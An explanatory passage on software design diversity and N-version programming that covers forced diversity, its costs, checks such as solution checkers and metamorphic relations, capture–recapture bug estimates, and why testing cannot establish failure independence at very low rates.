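Keeping teams apart stops them from copying each other's mistakes, but they can still make the same mistakes separately. In forced diversity, a manager tells the teams to use different methods, such as separate programming languages, algorithms or compilers. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, a report for the British nuclear industry, stress that the manager controls only the instructions given to the teams. The manager can tell one team to write in C and the other in Pascal,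 but whether the two programs then fail on different inputs depends on which mistakes each team makes, which survive testing and which inputs they affect.

Choosing different algorithms early in a project usually leads to different code, so it also reduces shared coding mistakes. It does less to prevent failures caused by a shared compiler, processor or operating system. For example, two very different control programs might run on the same operating system, which has a fault that appears when too many unfinished tasks fill its memory. A burst of alarms can trigger that fault for both programs at the same moment, and both then fail.

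The evidence for forced diversity is mixed. Popov, Stankovic and Strigini (2012), in *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'*, tested several such instructions on a large collection of programs. Some combinations reduced joint failures much more than separate development alone did, but the gains varied widely across instructions and problems. They found no simple rule such as "the more diversity the better".

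*The Effectiveness of Choice of Programming Language as a Diversity Seeking Decision* examined language alone, using thousands of contest programs written to three specifications. Language choice made no difference when the programs failed often, and pairs that combined C or C++ with Pascal did at least as well as other pairs. For programs written by language models, mixing languages or prompts helped very little.

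Littlewood and Miller showed with a model that mixing two methods can't make joint failure more likely if the methods are equally good and the teams are isolated. Salako and Strigini extended this to teams that share influences such as clarifications, test suites or deadlines. The theorem doesn't give the size of the gain, which may be zero.

### When the second method is worse

Forced diversity costs more than letting both teams work as they like, and it may lower the quality of the programs. A team that must avoid a method it knows well will probably write a worse program.

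Littlewood and Strigini suggest removing any weakness that brings no benefit, even if this makes the versions more alike. For example, if one team writes in Pascal and another in C, the Pascal compiler will reject many programs that mix up data types, while the C compiler will accept more of them. Giving the C team an extra checking tool makes the two teams' methods more similar, but it is usually worth doing because it prevents mistakes. It would be a bad idea if the strict rules made some routines much harder to write and the C team got those routines right because it didn't have to follow them.

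Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, calculated when forced diversity pays despite a difference in quality. Call a program unacceptable if it fails more often than the requirements allow. Method A produces an unacceptable program with probability *q*_A, and method B with a higher probability *q*_B. In the worst case, a pair is unacceptable whenever both its programs are. For one program from each method, this has probability:

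*q*_A *q*_B

If each team chooses its own method and picks A with probability α, the probability is:

(α*q*_A + (1 − α)*q*_B)²

Comparing the two expressions shows that forced diversity has the better worst case unless α exceeds 1 / (1 + √(*q*_A/*q*_B)). For the table's values of *q*_A = 5% and *q*_B = 50%, this threshold is 76%.

| How the project assigns methods | Pair unacceptable, worst case |
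|---|---|
| Both teams must use A | 0.25% |
| Each team chooses, picking A 90% of the time | 0.9% |
| One team must use A and the other B | 2.5% |
| Each team chooses, picking A 70% of the time | 3.4% |
| Each team chooses, picking A 50% of the time | 7.6% |

Forced diversity is insurance here for a project that doesn't know whether method A or method B is better. If the project knows that A is better, using A twice gives the best worst case but gives up the chance that A and B fail on different inputs.

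Popov and colleagues compared these options on contest programs for a problem called Factovisors, with 217 programs in C and 29 in Pascal. When they paired programs regardless of language, 2.3% of the pairs failed together on at least one input, compared with 1.6% when every pair had one C and one Pascal program. The gain came mainly from including more Pascal programs, of which 10% were faulty, compared with 21% of the C programs. When both programs in a pair were faulty, a C–Pascal pair was more likely to fail together (76% against about 60%). Two randomly chosen Pascal programs would both be faulty only about 1% of the time, so using Pascal twice would have been better still. Only three Pascal programs were faulty, so this is weak evidence.

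The cost is easier to justify for testing than for a system that runs both versions. A version used only for comparison can be slow and incomplete, because nobody will deploy it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that it can therefore be a simple prototype, which is cheaper and may contain fewer mistakes. They also consider having both sets of programmers work together on a single better program. Their main doubt is that people reviewing a finished solution sometimes overlook mistakes they wouldn't have made in writing their own.

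### Choosing by track record or ancestry

A tester who has several versions can choose a pair that has rarely failed together. Popov and colleagues examined the 162 pairs of launch interceptor programs with one program from each university and found that 126 never failed together in a million tests. In 54 of those pairs, both programs were faulty but failed on different inputs. The average pair failed 64 times less often than the average program, so choosing a pair without failure records would still have helped.

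Measuring how much two models' errors overlap requires knowing the correct answers for at least a sample of inputs. It is also easy to overrate the pair with the least overlap. Twelve models form 66 pairs, and the lowest overlap among them on one set of problems may be partly due to luck. Measuring that pair again on new problems gives a fairer estimate.

Choosing programs or models with unrelated origins does not require knowing the right answers. It works well for operating systems, since unrelated ones shared far fewer recorded flaws than related ones did. It is a weaker guide for language models, because even models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. Another limit is that unrelated programs still follow the same specification.

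### Checks that solve a different problem

A second program that does the same job is prone to the same mistakes. For example, many of the coding agents' launch interceptor programs used the circumcircle to test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. These programs would wrongly report that the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1) don't fit inside a circle of radius 6, because the points' circumcircle has a radius of 13.

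A solution checker tests an answer without finding it. If a program answers yes, the tester can require it to supply the center of a suitable circle, and the checker only has to measure three distances. This is simpler than solving the original problem, so there are fewer ways to get it wrong. But the faulty program answers no, so it supplies no center to check.

The checker could require evidence for a negative answer too. Two points more than 12 apart, or a triangle with no obtuse angle and a circumcircle of radius above 6, would prove that the points don't fit. The faulty program would give its circle of radius 13 as evidence, and the checker would reject it because the triangle has an obtuse angle. But whoever writes the checker has to know that obtuse triangles are different, and this is the case that the faulty programs mishandle.

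A metamorphic relation needs less geometry. Moving all three points by the same distance in the same direction should not change the answer, but this relation also holds for the wrong circle, so it doesn't expose the fault. A better relation is that if three points fit, they still fit after one of them moves to somewhere inside the triangle. An equilateral triangle with sides of 10 fits in a circle of radius 6. When its top corner moves down to (5,1), the faulty program changes its answer to no, which reveals the mistake. A metamorphic relation can therefore expose a fault that every version shares, but only if the fault breaks the relation.

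An inverse function turns the output back into the input. For example, a team can write records to a file in the one-page format, parse the file and check that the data are unchanged. If the same person wrote both programs and numbered the records from the wrong starting point in each, the data still come back unchanged, but other people's parsers will misread the file. The test also never includes a record with surplus bytes, because the writing program doesn't produce any.

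A proof against a formal specification covers every input. If the specification requires the smallest circle that contains the points, no valid proof exists for the faulty program. But if the person who wrote the specification made the same mistake as the programmer and required the circle through the points, the proof succeeds and the program counts as verified.

It therefore helps if someone other than the programmer writes the check from the original specification, without looking at the program. Both people may still misread the same passage. In the earlier example, the model wrote the postcondition separately but still followed the program's faulty algorithm.

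### Measuring what comparison misses

The easiest measurement is to run the comparison on old releases with known bugs and count how many it reports. The tester should leave out bugs originally found by comparison, since it will probably find most of them again. The inputs should come from the usual generator, because an input already known to trigger a bug doesn't show whether the generator would have produced one.

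If comparing the implementations exposes all of 30 replayed bugs, the tester can be 95% confident that it exposes at least 90% of bugs of that kind. But testers can replay only bugs that somebody noticed. A mistake that every implementation makes is less likely to have been noticed, so replay probably overstates how well comparison works.

A tester can also plant faults. Removing the check for surplus bytes from parser A alone shows whether the test inputs include records with surplus bytes and whether the recorded outputs reveal the difference. Removing it from A and B shows whether the person who examines the difference wrongly trusts the majority. If the tester removes it from all three, comparison will miss the fault, but the run shows whether a solution checker or a crash detector finds it. None of these trials shows how often real teams would all leave out the check.

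Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, used planted faults to measure how well code reading and testing complement each other. Two railway signaling programs each contained eight faults taken from real ones found at signaling contractors. Twenty-seven students looked for the faults by reading the code and 36 by running tests.

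| Checks applied | Faults missed on average |
|---|---|
| One code reading | 42.6% |
| One round of tests | 48.3% |
| Two code readings | 24.4% |
| Two rounds of tests | 30.6% |
| One of each | 18.9% |

One reader and one tester together missed fewer faults than the 20.6% expected if the two methods missed faults independently. Readers missed 70% of the faults in the labels that describe a train's route over the track, and testers missed 29%. Of the other faults, readers missed 33% and testers 55%. The improvement over the expected rate came entirely from one of the two programs, and sixteen faults are too few to show that reading and testing usually complement each other this well.

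Comparing the versions with a trusted reference program, as Knight and Leveson did, measures the real mistakes the versions share. It misses only the mistakes that the reference program also makes, for example because its programmers misread the same passage of the specification.

A team that has no reference program can take a random sample of the inputs on which its versions agreed and have someone work out the right answers from the specification. If 299 agreed outputs are all right, the team can be 95% confident that at most 1% of agreements on such inputs are wrong. This takes a lot of work, but it examines the tests that differential testers normally discard.

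### Why overlap between two bug finders misleads

Suppose two bug finders examine the same program. Each finds 40 bugs, and 32 of these are the same. Together they have found 48. Finder A found 32 of B's 40 bugs, or 80%. If A also finds 80% of all bugs, its 40 finds imply a total of 50, so only two remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting the marked ones in a second catch. The method is called capture–recapture, and its formula is:

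estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 40 × 40 / 32 = 50

The formula assumes that A's success rate on the bugs B found is the same as its rate on all bugs. Suppose the program has 200 bugs. A and B each have an independent 80% chance of finding each of 50 bugs, but neither can find the other 150, perhaps because both misread the same part of the specification.

| Bugs, on average | Program with 50 bugs | Program with 200 bugs |
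|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 40 | 40 |
| Found by B | 40 | 40 |
| Found by both | 32 | 32 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 152 |
| Estimated total | 50 | 50 |

The finders' reports are the same in both cases, so no calculation on these counts can distinguish the two programs. Adding more finders of the same kind wouldn't help.

The error follows from the covariance between the two finders' chances of detecting each bug. If N is the real number of bugs, and A and B detect a randomly chosen bug with probabilities *d*_A and *d*_B, the average counts give:

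estimated total = N × *d*_A *d*_B / (*d*_A *d*_B + covariance)

In the program with 200 bugs, each finder detects 20% of all bugs, so *d*_A *d*_B is 0.04. The covariance is 0.12, and the estimate is a quarter of the real total. Littlewood and colleagues proved that two methods miss a bug together more often than independence predicts exactly when this covariance is positive.

Song's comparison of Claude and GPT-5.4 as reviewers can be used to test capture–recapture because the number of planted errors, 150, was known. One reviewer found 56 errors and the other found 64, with 35 found by both. Capture–recapture therefore estimates a total of 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102, which would leave 17 still to find, but 65 actually remained. In the railway experiment, the average counts give estimates of 7.9 and 9.2 for programs that each contained eight faults. The second estimate is too high because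 the methods tended to miss different faults. When two finders probably miss many of the same errors, the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

### Why testing can't establish independence at very low failure rates

Butler and Finelli (1991) argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot feasibly show that separately written versions fail independently enough to meet aviation's limit of about one failure in a billion hours.

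In one example, a system receives one input a second and votes on the outputs of three versions, each of which fails once in a million inputs. If the versions fail independently, the system fails with a probability of about one in 100 million per hour. If they don't, the probability could be as high as about one in 100. The claimed reliability therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence.

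Testing whether versions fail independently requires observing joint failures, or running the versions long enough to show that joint failures are rare. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, a given pair would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the real rate is once in 10 million hours, a system that ran for 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. The engineers might take the absence of joint failures as proof of independence, although the system would fail about 1,000 times as often as they had calculated.

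An experiment can refute independence when joint failures are common enough to observe, as Knight and Leveson's did. At very low failure rates, Butler and Finelli write, "negative results are possible, but never positive", meaning that an experiment could refute independence but not establish it.

They also consider a model that predicts joint failures from things that engineers can measure. Confirming that the model holds at very low failure rates would take more testing than measuring one system's failure rate directly. No physical law describes how programmers make mistakes, so researchers can't derive the model from theory either.

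The argument matters much less for ordinary software, where a joint failure rate of one in 10,000 may be good enough. Suppose a team runs *n* random tests and sees no joint failure. It can be 95% confident that the joint failure rate is below *r* if (1 − *r*)ⁿ is at most 0.05, which requires about 3/*r* tests.

| Joint failure rate to rule out | Trusted tests without a joint failure | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
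|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 30 seconds |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 35 days |
| 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | 95 years |

The team must know the right answer to each trusted test, so comparing the versions with each other is not enough. At five minutes per answer, one person would need about 250 hours to complete the first row. The result applies only to inputs like those tested and to the programs as they were when tested, so a fix to either program can invalidate it.

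Even a million trusted tests with no joint failure rule out only joint failure rates above about three in a million. Popov and colleagues note that a million tests are far too few to show whether two programs that each fail once in 100,000 inputs fail independently, which would mean a joint rate of one in 10 billion. They consider independence less important than the joint rate itself. If two programs each fail once in a million inputs and fail together 30 times as often as independence predicts, they still fail together only three times in 100 billion inputs.

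### An allowance for common causes

Hardware engineers don't assume that two identical pumps fail independently. A flood can disable both, they may share a power supply, or a technician may make the same mistake on each. Engineers allow for this with a *beta factor*, β, the share of a component's failures that have a cause affecting both copies. If each pump fails with probability *p*, the usual formula is:

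P(both fail) = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The first term covers common causes, and the second covers separate failures, which the formula treats as independent. With *p* = 0.001 and β = 5%, both pumps fail 51 times in a million, compared with once in a million under full independence. Almost all of the 51 come from common causes, so a second pump can make the system at most 1/β, or 20, times as reliable.

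Engineers estimate β for hardware from records of similar equipment and how well the design separates the two copies. Values of 1% to 10% are common. They can reduce β by putting the copies in different rooms with different power supplies, but separating copies of a program this way does not remove its faults. Butler and Finelli think independence is a reasonable assumption for physical failures in well-separated computers, though not for design faults.

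For two different programs, the nearest equivalent of β is the chance that the second program fails when the first has failed. The table applies values from earlier experiments to two programs that each fail once in 1,000 inputs.

| β | Where the value comes from | Both fail, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Full independence | 1 |
| 2% | Average pair of the students' launch interceptor programs | 21 |
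| 15% | Average pair of the coding agents' programs | 151 |
| 100% | Student version 8 paired with version 20 | 1,000 |

A project can't tell in advance which row describes its own programs, and β may change as the programs improve. Popov and colleagues imagined both universities' launch interceptor programs becoming 100 times more reliable. If a pair stayed 64 times as reliable as one program, which amounts to a fixed β, its joint failure rate would be about one in 10 million. If the pair's joint failure rate instead stayed 30 times what independence would give, it would be about one in a billion. They know of no theory that favors either prediction.
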